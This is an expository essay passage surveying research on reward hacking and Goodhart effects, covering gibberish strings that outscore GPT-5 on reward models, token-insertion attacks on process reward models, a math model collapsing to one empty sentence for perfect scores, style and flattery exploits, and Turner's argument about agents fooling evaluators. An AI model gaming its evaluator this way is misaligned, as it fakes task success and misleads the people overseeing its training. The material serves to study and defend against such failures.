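Gao and colleagues didn't vary the dimension of the input independently of model size, so their curves can't show whether it matters. If anything, their results count against the conjecture when dimension is measured by the length of the vector that represents each token. Larger language models usually use longer vectors, so the larger proxies had higher-dimensional inputs by this measure, and they were harder to overoptimize. But they also had more parameters, which could easily hide a harmful effect of dimension.

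The gold model is a neural network with the same architecture as the proxies, so it may share some of their errors, which the experiment would then miss. The experiment also can't reveal cases in which annotators' choices differ from what they really want.

### Later measurements

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the setup with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, to find out how the peak gold score depends on the number of comparisons, M. Gao and colleagues hadn't managed to describe this relationship cleanly.

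Their theory treats the quality of each possible response as an independent normal draw with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the labels contain no information about any others. The designer can therefore do no better than pick the best response that appears in the data. This limits the average gain to

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the KL divergence allowed and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1 and no limit on K, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.8 standard deviations, and 300,000 allow 5.2. So 500 times as much data raises the limit by only 37%.

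The measured peaks followed this pattern. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation between datasets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons, while a straight line in M explained 57%. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain. The pattern also held when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

The formula couldn't have contained the dimension of the input, because the theory treats responses as separate items on a list, where nothing about one response helps to predict another's quality. A real reward model generalizes from one response to others, and dimension could affect how well it does so.

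Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied creative writing with a different kind of judge, a language model that reads two stories and picks the better one. Their gold model had 32 billion parameters and was trained on Reddit votes. They measured the writing models trained with these judges by Elo rating, calculated from wins in pairwise comparisons. Larger judges again produced better results, and for judges that answer directly, the improvement continued even when the judge was larger than the writer.

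Stronger optimization sometimes helped. When the researchers cut the penalty for leaving the starting model (the KL penalty) from 0.1 to 0.002, the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122. Those runs evidently hadn't gone far enough to overoptimize. Gao and colleagues had found that a KL penalty works much like stopping early, so a strong one can keep the model from reaching the peak as well as prevent the decline after it.

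### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

The falls in these experiments are gradual. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, looked for much larger errors by giving a search more freedom. They used reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty, to train a language model to get high scores from a reward model. The setup allowed the search to produce text that isn't language. The search used only the scores and had no access to the reward model's weights or gradients.

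The main target was an 8-billion-parameter model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. For each of 100 prompts, the researchers scored eight responses from the search and compared them with GPT-5's answer:

| Source of the response | Average score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | +17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Search, before training | −18.15 | 1.1% |
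| Search, after training | +43.78 | 100% |

The winning responses were strings of repeated fragments, programming terms and words from several languages. When the task was to write a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, one of these strings scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63.

This is good evidence for three of the conjecture's premises: the reward model scores some inputs far too high, a search can find those inputs, and they are worthless by the true objective, unlike the altered panda photograph.

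Such inputs seem to be rare, since none of the random strings beat GPT-5's answer. If 800 strings were tested, the same number as for the search, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. On a second reward model, built from a different language model, 1% of the random strings beat GPT-5's answer. The search also succeeded there, with an average score of +14.81, compared with +8.12 for GPT-5. So reward models usually give low scores, rather than random ones, to text unlike their training data, but a search can find exceptions.

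The same finding makes gibberish less of a threat in ordinary training, which starts from a fluent model. Kwa and colleagues' best string of random-looking tokens added about 10 nats of KL divergence from the starting model per token. Repetitive gibberish is more predictable, so suppose it adds only 1. A response of 2,048 tokens then adds about 2,000 nats and scores 26 points higher than GPT-5's answer. By this rough calculation, a KL penalty with β above 0.013 would outweigh that gain.

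### Does a longer input make the search easier?

Zhang and colleagues also provide some evidence about dimension. They truncated strings from another version of the search, whose full-length strings averaged +33.64, and scored what was left. The shortest pieces had negative scores, and longer ones fluctuated at modest positive values. The average was still only about +7 at 1,792 tokens, but adding the last 256 tokens raised it to more than 30.

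If many small errors were adding up, as in Goodfellow's linear classifier, the score should have climbed steadily with length. The sudden jump looks more like the effect of a pattern that works only when nearly complete. But the search had optimized full-length strings, so the shortened ones aren't the best it could have found at those lengths. A proper test would run a separate search for each length.

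Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, came closer to this. They studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution to a math problem instead of the whole response. Using gradients, they looked for tokens that raise the score of flawed solutions when inserted into them, with separate searches for 1, 50 and 100 tokens. These are the average scores when they added the tokens to solutions of eight new problems:

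| Tokens the search could choose | Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | Skywork, 7 billion | Qwen, 7 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| 50 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

For the smallest model, the attack got much stronger as the search controlled more tokens. Letting the search set a single input vector directly, instead of choosing one real token, was enough to raise the model's scores substantially. Both results fit Fort's idea that the size of the input an attacker controls matters.

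The search mostly failed on the two larger models, although it controlled just as many tokens. So something other than the number of tokens, such as the evaluator's size or training, must matter a great deal. The test is small, and a failed search doesn't prove that no harmful tokens exist. For the Qwen model, scores on the problems used for the search actually fell, from 0.66 with no added tokens to 0.44 with 100.

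### Failures in readable text

The Qwen model was easy to exploit by other means. When Tiwari and colleagues used its scores to train a small language model on competition math, the average score reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps, and the share of correct answers fell to zero. The trained model answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The Qwen model's task is to find wrong steps, and this sentence contains none.

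Training against the smaller Skywork model produced elaborate but wrong responses. The scores it gave rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. To see how much of the gain came from style, the researchers had another language model rephrase the responses without changing the mathematics. On new problems, training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472. Wording therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%.

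The other 57% wasn't necessarily better reasoning, since the answers were still wrong. The language model had only 1.5 billion parameters and could hardly solve any of these problems to begin with, so it had little chance of raising its scores by solving more of them. A stronger model might have learned more mathematics and less style.

Ordinary testing gave little warning. Rephrasing existing solutions lowered the larger Skywork model's score by only 0.02 on average. A reward model's score can therefore appear not to depend on style when nobody is optimizing it. A more revealing test was to delete the question and keep only the solution. This lowered the Qwen model's score by just 0.07 on average, so the score depended little on whether the solution answered the question.

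Length and flattery are more familiar failures of this kind. Reward models often give higher scores to longer answers, whatever their quality, and to answers that agree with the user. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* explains both failures with the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. People's preferences depend on many features, including truth, tone and safety, and a reward model compresses these features into one number. This preserves the features that are easy to measure, but responses that differ greatly in quality can get the same score. An optimizer then picks whichever of these responses is easiest to produce.

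This explanation is nearly the reverse of the conjecture about dimension, because it attributes failure to a proxy using too few features rather than too many. It explains failures involving length better, since a proxy whose only input was the number of words would fail in the same way if longer answers were usually better in its training data.

Flattery often comes from the annotators' preferences. If people prefer answers that agree with them, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will also reward agreement. Changing the input would remove this error only if it hid the features that reveal flattery, and those features probably also carry useful information.

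Dimension is a more plausible cause of the gibberish than of the readable failures. Comparisons between ordinary responses can't cover the vast number of possible strings, and an optimizer can change a long string in many places to find a version that the reward model scores wrongly. But the experiments don't separate the effect of dimension from that of sparse training data. Designers who keep their models close to fluent text are also more likely to encounter the readable failures.

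### Do evaluators with fewer features hold up longer?

Larger evaluators withstood optimization better than smaller ones in experiments by Gao et al., Raychev et al. and Tiwari et al. Larger evaluators can represent more features, so these results are some evidence against high dimension as the cause of the failures. If it were the cause, evaluators that rely on fewer features should withstand more optimization. But larger models also tend to judge more accurately, so removing features might still help if accuracy stayed the same.

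An information bottleneck trains a model to keep as little information about its input as possible while still predicting the right answer. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) applies this to reward models and reports that the compact representation helps detect reward hacking and restrain it during training. This somewhat supports the conjecture about input dimension. But the reward model still reads the whole response, and a search can still change all of it. The bottleneck may help because it discards misleading features such as style. If the features it kept were useful for prediction but misleading, having fewer of them would be no safer.

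Rubrics and checklists reduce the number of features more visibly. If an evaluator answers ten yes-or-no questions about a response and adds up the results, the score depends on only ten inputs. But if a language model answers the questions, each answer comes from a learned proxy that reads the full text, and gibberish might fool it. Even if the answers are always right, the optimizer can neglect everything the checklist leaves out, as in Neth's example of happiness and beauty. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists rubric grading among the settings in which models learn to exploit their evaluators.

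The collapse of the model trained against Qwen's scores illustrates the risk of narrow criteria. That evaluator reads whole solutions but scores each one by its lowest-scoring step. This rule may have protected it from inserted tokens, because raising one step's score doesn't raise the solution's score if another step stays low, but it also let a single empty sentence get a perfect score.

Ensembles keep all the features and combine several evaluators instead. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles reduced overoptimization. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues conclude in the title of one of these papers that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining process reward models with different weaknesses. These methods don't depend on the dimension of the input, since every member of the ensemble reads the same text.

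Raychev and colleagues compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer directly. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often at every size tested, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the writers trained with direct judges were better. Their average advantage at the peak was 126 Elo points, or a win rate of about 67%. After the peak, writers trained with reasoning judges lost 130 points on average, while those trained with direct judges lost 60.

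A judge can become less useful for training a writer even as it gets more accurate. Training against one reasoning judge produced a better writer when the judge's accuracy was 79.2% than after further training had raised that accuracy to 82.3%.

The result may not generalize. The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, and the gold model answers directly, which could favor judges that do the same. When Raychev and colleagues had another large model compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the story from the writer trained by a direct judge in 42 pairs, close to the 40 expected by chance. Highly rated writers could also have obvious flaws. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best-rated writer trained by a direct judge began with the same line.

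None of these experiments varies the number of features while holding the labels, accuracy and search strength fixed. Without such a test, the results give some support for using evaluators with fewer features as a defense, but they don't show that dimension was the cause.

### Can fresh labels repair the proxy?

Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks exploitable evaluators threaten many plans for training safe AI. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) explains that these plans use a helper model to train or check a main model. When the helper supplies the training signal, fooling it earns a reward, so training pushes the main model to exploit the helper's errors. The post rates this risk as high for reward models and for debate between AI systems, but low to medium for imitating human examples, because the main model then gains nothing by fooling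 a helper.

Gleave uses KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any person, to show that more capable helpers may not be robust without special effort. A team that included FAR.AI researchers trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of their games by exploiting KataGo's weaknesses.

Critics reply that the reward model only has to be right about what the main model currently produces, not about every possible input. If people keep labeling fresh outputs, they will see the responses that exploit the reward model, mark them as bad, and use these labels to retrain it. Some errors will remain, but each round of labels makes a little more optimization safe. On this view, a fragile reward model makes training more expensive but not dangerous, and companies have good commercial reasons to reduce the cost.

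Gao and colleagues worked out what their curve for reinforcement learning implies for this process. If training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by

β × d × log k.

A designer who stops each stage at its peak and then collects new labels would repeat the first stage each time, so ten stages would give ten times the original gain. This calculation assumes that α and β don't change from one stage to the next. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail after some number of stages, but they don't know how many.

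Gleave accepts that fresh labels help but thinks the main model might find new errors faster than annotators can correct the old ones. The central disagreement is therefore how many labels are needed, and the dimension of the input could affect that number. Training could take an impractical number of labels if each correction removes only one of a huge number of unrelated errors, but it could take far fewer if a few examples teach the reward model that all gibberish is bad.

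Designers can also look for errors before the main model finds them. According to Zhang and colleagues, *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Alexander Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) trains an attacker to write responses that the target reward model scores highly while other reward models disagree. These responses are good candidates for retraining. But the attacker writes only readable text, so it would not find the strings that Zhang and colleagues found. Gleave also cites a 2022 study in which language models remained exploitable even after a lot of training on adversarial examples.

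Labels can correct only the errors that annotators notice. Anyone can see that a string of repeated code fragments is not a story, so people could label gibberish reliably and perhaps cheaply. A flattering answer or an elegant but false proof is much harder to catch, and an annotator who approves of it trains the reward model to score it even higher.

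## Failures with few inputs and successes with many

In general, high input dimension does not explain why optimization breaks proxies. Selection can go badly wrong with a single variable, and some proxies with 150,528 inputs give good results even when a search follows their gradient.

### One variable, then two

In *The Three Levels of Goodhart’s Curse*, Scott Garrabrant gives an example with one variable. The proxy score U is a whole number from 0 to 1,000, with every value equally likely. The true value V equals U, except that it drops to 0 when U is 1,000. The two have a correlation of 0.994, yet picking the candidate with the highest U gives these averages:

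| Candidates | Chance that the pick has U = 1,000 | Average true value of the pick |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% | 499 |
| 10 | 1% | 900 |
| 31 | 3% | 939 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 367 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 7 |

With 1,000 candidates, selection already does worse than choosing at random. Garrabrant put the drop there by hand, and a designer could find it by checking all 1,001 values, whereas no one can check every input to an image classifier. Having few inputs makes a flaw easier to find, but it doesn't make the flaw less harmful.

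Garrabrant's other example starts with two correlated normal variables, which are safe to select on, and removes every point outside a circle around the average. With a correlation of 0.8 and a radius of 3, this removes only about 3% of points. The highest possible U is then 3, where V is 0, no better than average. The true value of the pick peaks at about 1.4 with one or two hundred candidates, then falls to about 1.3 with 1,000 and 0.6 with a million. Without the circle, it would be 2.6 with 1,000 candidates and 3.9 with a million.

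### Small decision problems

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same rise and fall in small decision problems, where an agent moves between a fixed set of states by choosing actions. These included grids, trees and random networks of 2 to 512 states. For each problem, they drew a true reward and a second reward at random and blended them into proxies at various distances from the true reward. In 19.3% of 30,400 tests, the true reward rose and then fell as they optimized the proxy harder.

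They explain this geometrically, describing an agent's behavior by how often it takes each action in each state. Total reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, and the possible behaviors form a solid with flat faces. An optimizer moves straight in the direction that raises the proxy fastest until it reaches a face, then slides along that face, which can lower the true reward.

Optimizing a proxy can lower the true reward even when the input has only two dimensions. Let the proxy be 2x + y and the true reward 2x − y, and suppose x can't exceed 1 and y can't exceed 3. Starting from zero, the optimizer moves two units in x for every unit in y, until it reaches x = 1 and y = 0.5. The proxy is then 2.5 and the true reward 1.5. After that, only y can increase, and when it reaches 3, the proxy is 5 and the true reward is −1.

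Karwowski and colleagues found this pattern in a problem with two states and two actions, where the possible behaviors also have just two dimensions. When they varied the number of states separately, the size of the drop didn't change significantly. The angle between the proxy and the true reward mattered more, with a correlation of 0.29.

This is fairly direct evidence against dimension as the cause, but these proxies were random blends. Dimension could still matter for a proxy learned from a fixed number of examples, which would probably make larger errors in a problem with more inputs, as the linear proxy with noisy weights does.

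The same geometry gives an early-stopping rule that requires an upper limit on the angle between the two rewards. The rule prevented every drop, but stopping early lost an average of 10% to 44% of the true reward, depending on the type of problem.

### Leaving something out

A proxy can also fail because it has too few inputs, as in Neth's example of happiness and beauty. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a recommendation system with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true objective is the sum of all four, and limited resources keep the sum of their squares at or below 100. The designers find diversity and well-being hard to measure, so the proxy adds up only ad revenue and engagement quality.

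Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, that revenue and quality start at 3, and that the other two start at 6.4:

| Stage | Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy's maximum | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Adding a third attribute to the proxy would help, but the system would still end at 17.3, below where it started.

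The loss is limited here because no attribute can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that without this limit, the loss can be arbitrarily large for any proxy that increases with the attributes it includes but omits at least one. The result requires that an omitted attribute can fall far enough, and that states of the world far enough away in any direction are either impossible or bad. It holds with as few as two attributes in total.

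They also suggest two remedies. If the optimizer can hold the omitted attributes constant, every gain in the proxy is a real gain. Otherwise, the designer can keep changing the proxy so that it contains the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resources, which in the example are the scarcest ones. Revenue and quality are therefore a good proxy until they reach 5, after which the designer should switch to the other two. Switching proxies guarantees improvement only if the optimizer doesn't waste resources and the designer switches often enough.

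Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy is completely safe. They call it unhackable if no change in behavior can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each room at 1 point:

- **A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable.** It ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.
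- **A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable.** It never ranks one set of rooms above another that the owner likes better.

Including every room in the proxy doesn't guarantee safety either. If the attic is worth 1 point to the owner, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 3, a proxy that gives each room 1 point ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone. The owner would get 2.5 points instead of 3.

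Even the safe proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 1 true point and 0 proxy points. Cleaning the attic with a 50% chance, and otherwise doing nothing, earns an average of 0.5 of each. The second option therefore scores higher on the proxy but is worse for the owner. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that, across all random behaviors, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant.

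This standard is too strict to predict failures well, as they partly acknowledge. A proxy fails it by reversing any pair, even one that no optimizer would come across. A robot that fully optimizes the attic-and-bedroom proxy still cleans both rooms. Nearly every proxy fails the standard whatever the size of its input, so the standard can't show whether larger inputs make things worse.

These examples refute the claim that proxies break only when their inputs have high dimension. But the proxies in them are simple formulas, which fail because of limits on what is possible or because they leave something out. Mindermann was mainly concerned with neural networks whose errors an optimizer exploits the way an adversarial attack would. We can test that idea by keeping the input large and changing something else.

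### Images from classifiers

Following the gradient of an ordinary image classifier's class score makes imperceptible, meaningless changes to an image, according to *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022). In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) tried the same search on a ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples. They started from random blurry images with the typical colors and layout of a class, then took 60 gradient steps toward a higher score for that class. This produced recognizable animals and objects at 224 × 224 pixels.

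Both kinds of classifier take 150,528 numbers as input, so the difference must come from training. The training attacks had a Euclidean length of at most 3, while the search could move up to 40, so robustness to small changes also improved the results of a much longer search. This happened even though the robust classifier was only 45% accurate on ImageNet.

The starting images may have helped, since they already resembled the class a little. But *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) reports that searches maximizing a single internal feature of a robust network also produced recognizable patterns from other starting points, including random noise. Salvatore and colleagues got mostly noise from moderately robust CIFAR-10 networks, probably in part because their search stopped as soon as confidence passed 90%, while the other searches kept going.

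The pictures were also less realistic than one of their scores suggests. Santurkar and colleagues used the Inception Score, which is high when another classifier confidently recognizes varied objects in the images. Their ImageNet pictures scored 259, above the 233 of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. But on a measure that compares generated images with real ones, their pictures scored 36.0 and BigGAN's scored 7.4, where lower is better. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which can also make other classifiers overconfident. So optimizing images against one learned proxy also raised their score from another.

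A robust classifier can also learn the wrong thing. One trained to tell horses from zebras apparently associated horses with blue sky, so optimizing a zebra picture toward "horse" didn't produce a plausible horse.

### Changing the search instead of the model

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, searched for images that CLIP would match to a caption. They kept the model fixed and changed how they searched. Adjusting the pixels directly gave noise-like patterns, as in the search by Salvatore and colleagues. They then built each image as a sum of layers, from a single pixel stretched over the whole picture to a full 224 × 224 grid, and adjusted all the layers at once. This produced natural-looking images of volcanoes, city streets and flags.

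The new method increases the number of dimensions. If it uses every size from 1 to 224, as the formula suggests, the search adjusts about 11.3 million numbers instead of 150,528. It can still reach every noisy image it could reach before, because the full-size layer is still there, but it takes a different path. Adjusting the one-pixel layer changes the whole picture, so its gradient adds up the effects on all 50,176 pixels, and broad patterns probably grow much faster than fine ones. Fort and Whitaker say they lack a complete theory of why this works.

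The layers alone weren't enough, and the search also needed random shifts and noise at every step. Some CLIP models gave poor images for no obvious reason. The main evidence is a set of example pictures, with no measured success rate. Still, *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) adopted the method for the same purpose, because searching freely over pixels can exploit quirks of one model and give images that carry little meaning for other models.

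The method didn't remove every exploit. CLIP also gives high scores to pictures that contain the written caption, so the researchers had to subtract points for visible text. A search that avoids noise can still find exploits that people can read, as with the reward models that favored reassuring phrases.

### Proteins that exist only on the computer

Protein design is a harder test because a laboratory can check the result. AlphaFold2 is a neural network that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids and gives the prediction a confidence score. A designer can search for a sequence whose predicted shape has a high score. With 20 possible amino acids at each position, a protein of 100 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences.

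Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022), in *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, did this for proteins of 65 to 130 amino acids meant to assemble into symmetric groups. Each search started from a random sequence and usually needed a few hundred steps. The team made 150 of the designs in bacteria, and almost none dissolved in useful amounts. They suspected that the search had found adversarial sequences, and compared them with the unrealistic images that come from optimizing inputs to image classifiers.

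They then kept the predicted shapes and threw away the sequences. ProteinMPNN, a separate network that proposes sequences for a given shape, generated 24 to 48 new sequences for each one. The team used AlphaFold2 only to check these new sequences.

| | Sequences from the AlphaFold2 search | Sequences from ProteinMPNN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Designs tested | 150 | 96 |
| Dissolved in large amounts | almost none | 71 |
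| Median yield per liter of culture | 9 mg | 247 mg |
| Confirmed to form the right group | 0 | at least 21 |

*Robust deep learning based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN* (Dauparas, Anishchenko and colleagues, 2022) reports 73 soluble designs instead of 71 for what appears to be the same experiment. Seven crystal structures closely matched the designs, so the original search had found workable shapes but given them bad sequences.

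AlphaFold2 took the same kind of input in both rounds, and it still had its errors in the second. But the second search compared only dozens of sequences per shape, and they came from a model trained on real proteins. This resembles best-of-n sampling from a good starting model. *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning* found a similar benefit. Filtering designs from an older, physics-based method with AlphaFold2 or another predictor raised the success rate nearly tenfold.

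The outcome didn't depend on size either. With redesigned sequences, Wicky and colleagues made rings of up to 1,550 amino acids, more than ten times the length of the proteins that had failed. They confirmed the structures of three by electron microscopy. Some early designs also worked. *Possibilities of Using De Novo Design for Generating Diverse Functional Food Enzymes*, a review, reports that 62 of 129 proteins designed by a similar search against an older predictor, trRosetta, were soluble and had the expected structure.

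### A pipeline that follows the gradient

BindCraft designs proteins that attach to a chosen target by following AlphaFold2's gradient directly. *One-shot Design of Functional Protein Binders with Bindcraft* (Pacesa, Nickel and Schellhaas, 2025) reports laboratory success rates of 10% to 100%, depending on the target. Princeton University course slides, titled *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (2026), give an overall rate of 46%.

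*Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design* describes the three steps:

1. A gradient search through a version of AlphaFold2 trained on groups of proteins designs the binder and its position on the target.
2. ProteinMPNN or a variant rewrites the parts of the binder that don't touch the target.
3. A version of AlphaFold2 that has never seen groups of proteins checks the result, along with several other filters.

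The second step doesn't change the contact surface, so the part that binds still comes from optimizing a learned proxy by gradient. This makes BindCraft stronger evidence than the redesigned proteins of Wicky and colleagues, whose sequences ProteinMPNN generated from scratch. But the two projects differ in their goals, networks, searches and filters, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most.

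Success also varies outside the original tests. *Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides* used the pipeline to design short protein fragments. It found strong binders for the cancer-related protein MDM2 and for one site on the protein WDR5, but detected no binding for designs aimed at the PD-1/PD-L1 interface, a common target of cancer drugs.

The predictors are still easy to fool. *Designing novel solenoid proteins with in silico evolution* describes a family of coiled proteins that failed in the laboratory despite high AlphaFold2 confidence. The search had reached some of them in as few as five rounds, which may have been a warning sign. In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) changed up to 40% of the amino acids in 200 proteins, sometimes choosing changes that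 should destabilize them. AlphaFold 3's predicted shapes stayed the same when they should have changed, which is the opposite of the panda error.

A second predictor can catch some of these errors. When Wicky and colleagues ran their failed sequences through a different network, RoseTTAFold2, its confidence scores were low for most of them but high for almost all the redesigned ones. *Design of linear and cyclic peptide binders from protein sequence information* uses a similar check, on the grounds that two independently trained networks are unlikely to produce the same wrong answer. The check is presumably weaker when the two networks are versions of the same model, as in BindCraft.

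### Few or many inputs, broken or not

High dimension is therefore neither necessary for failure nor enough to cause it. It could still make failure more likely, and a few chosen examples can't rule that out.

| | The true objective suffers | The result is good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Few inputs** | Two states and two actions: the true reward rises, then falls (Karwowski and colleagues) | Three rooms: a robot rewarded for the attic and bedroom cleans both, and the proxy is unhackable if the robot can't act at random (Skalse and colleagues) |
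| **Many inputs** | Protein sequences optimized against AlphaFold2: almost none of 150 dissolve in useful amounts (Wicky and colleagues) | A robust classifier reading 150,528 numbers: gradient ascent gives recognizable objects (Santurkar and colleagues) |

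## Judging whole situations

Classifiers, reward models and protein predictors judge one object at a time. An AI that plans ahead needs a proxy that judges whole situations, such as a kitchen after a robot has cleaned it or, for the smile maximizer, the entire world. In the 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Zack Davis discusses whether progress on robust image classifiers is a good sign for such proxies.

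### Distance, labels and limits

Designers who train models on adversarial examples assume that every image within a small distance of a cat photograph still shows a cat, so one human label covers all of them. A commenter on Davis's essay objects that this assumption doesn't hold for situations. For example, swapping one clear liquid for another in a hospital drip can kill the patient, even though it changes the scene far less than repainting the whole ward, which hardly matters.

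Without a suitable measure of distance between situations, people would have to label them one by one. The commenter expects this to be slow and expensive because current training methods need so many examples. Adversarial training also needs a stated limit on what the attacker may change. For pixels the limit might be 8/255, but there is no obvious equivalent for an AI that can act on the world.

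Labels can be unreliable even for small, finished tasks. AgentRewardBench pairs AI agents' attempts at computer tasks with human verdicts. According to *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 of these attempts that had apparently succeeded and judged that 8 had failed. In one, the agent had to find an item pictured with a desktop screenshot but chose one with a mobile screenshot.

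Automatic tests can also make the opposite error, rejecting attempts that succeeded. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) examined OSWorld-Verified, a set of computer tasks with scripts that check the result. Every attempt the scripts accepted was a success, but one annotator found 37 successful attempts among those the scripts had rejected, and another found 35. In one case, the script rejected the attempt because it checked only column C of a spreadsheet and the agent had added its column at D.

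Another commenter on Davis's essay doubts that the boundary between good and bad situations is smooth enough to learn. A tiny change to a business plan can decide whether the company succeeds, so the boundary may be as intricate as a fractal. Someone replies in the thread that a boundary can be learnable without being smooth. An optimizer also may not need the whole boundary, since it needs only one good plan. A designer could require that the plan still work after small changes.

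### The dispute over faces

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile. If an AI's goals left out boredom, for instance, its ideal future might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose looks wrong, yet image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. Someone drawing a face or writing down human values from memory might forget something, but a model that learns from many examples tends to make smaller errors.

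Grace's argument works only if AI can learn values about as well as it learns faces, and if small errors in values do little harm. To support the second premise, Grace points out that people already differ in their values, and that a future shaped by somebody else's values needn't be a catastrophe.

Critics answer that generating faces is an easier task, because a generator produces typical faces, whereas an agent looks for whatever scores highest. They would be impressed if the image that scored highest as a face looked human. Results from ordinary image classifiers support this objection. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) adjusted a mosaic of colored blocks until a classifier labeled it a tabby cat with 99% probability. But gradient ascent on robust classifiers produces recognizable objects, so whether the objection holds depends on how the evaluator was trained.

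Defenders reply that nobody needs to maximize the score. Face generators work by sampling, and even the most probable point in a generator's internal space gives a normal face. An AI could likewise sample the kinds of plans people make rather than search for the highest-scoring one.

This works well if typical plans are good enough. A designer who wants much better ones has to select for quality, and then the critics' problem returns. One example in the comments on Davis's essay is a video game in which random button presses have less than a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of beating the first boss. A million recordings of random play will almost certainly contain no win. A model trained on them can imitate random play very well, but if someone asks it for a winning game, nothing in its data shows what one looks like.

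The two sides are therefore partly talking about different tasks. Grace's example is good evidence that AI can learn a complicated concept without dropping an essential part, but we can infer little from it about whether a learned evaluator stays accurate when a search looks for the plans it scores highest. How much that accuracy matters depends on how far beyond ordinary plans the designer wants to go.

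### Turner's case against maximizing evaluations

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that designers should give up on agents whose goal is a high score from an evaluator. Suppose an evaluator predicts how many diamonds a plan will produce, and an agent's only goal is to get the highest prediction. If some plan would trick the evaluator into an enormous prediction, the agent will choose it over any plan that really makes diamonds. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against an equally intelligent agent, and about 90% confident that nobody will do so even if the evaluator is somewhat smarter than the agent.

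Turner illustrates the alternative with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about whether she would judge him to be working hard, but then he gains by fooling her. If she instead makes him care about the work itself, he walks away from his friends when he notices that their talk about video games will distract him in class. He compares a few plans and picks a good one, but he never looks for a plan that his own judgment would overrate.

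The argument doesn't apply to every use of a reward model. Turner has no objection in principle to scoring behavior during training, because an agent that learns from scores doesn't necessarily end up wanting high scores. The number of options also matters. Turner expects little trouble if an agent chooses from a short list of actions, but serious trouble if an action can be three paragraphs of text. This resembles the conjecture about dimension, but it concerns the size of the search space rather than the size of the evaluator's input.

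Critics have raised several objections:

- **The evaluator doesn't have to be perfect.** It only has to be good enough that this particular agent can't exploit its remaining errors.
- **Instilling values can go wrong too.** If the designers mistakenly reward a plan that makes pictures of diamonds, the agent may learn to want pictures. The mother might get a son who loves a challenge, takes harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades.
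- **Comparing only a few plans isn't safe in itself.** It depends on where those plans come from.
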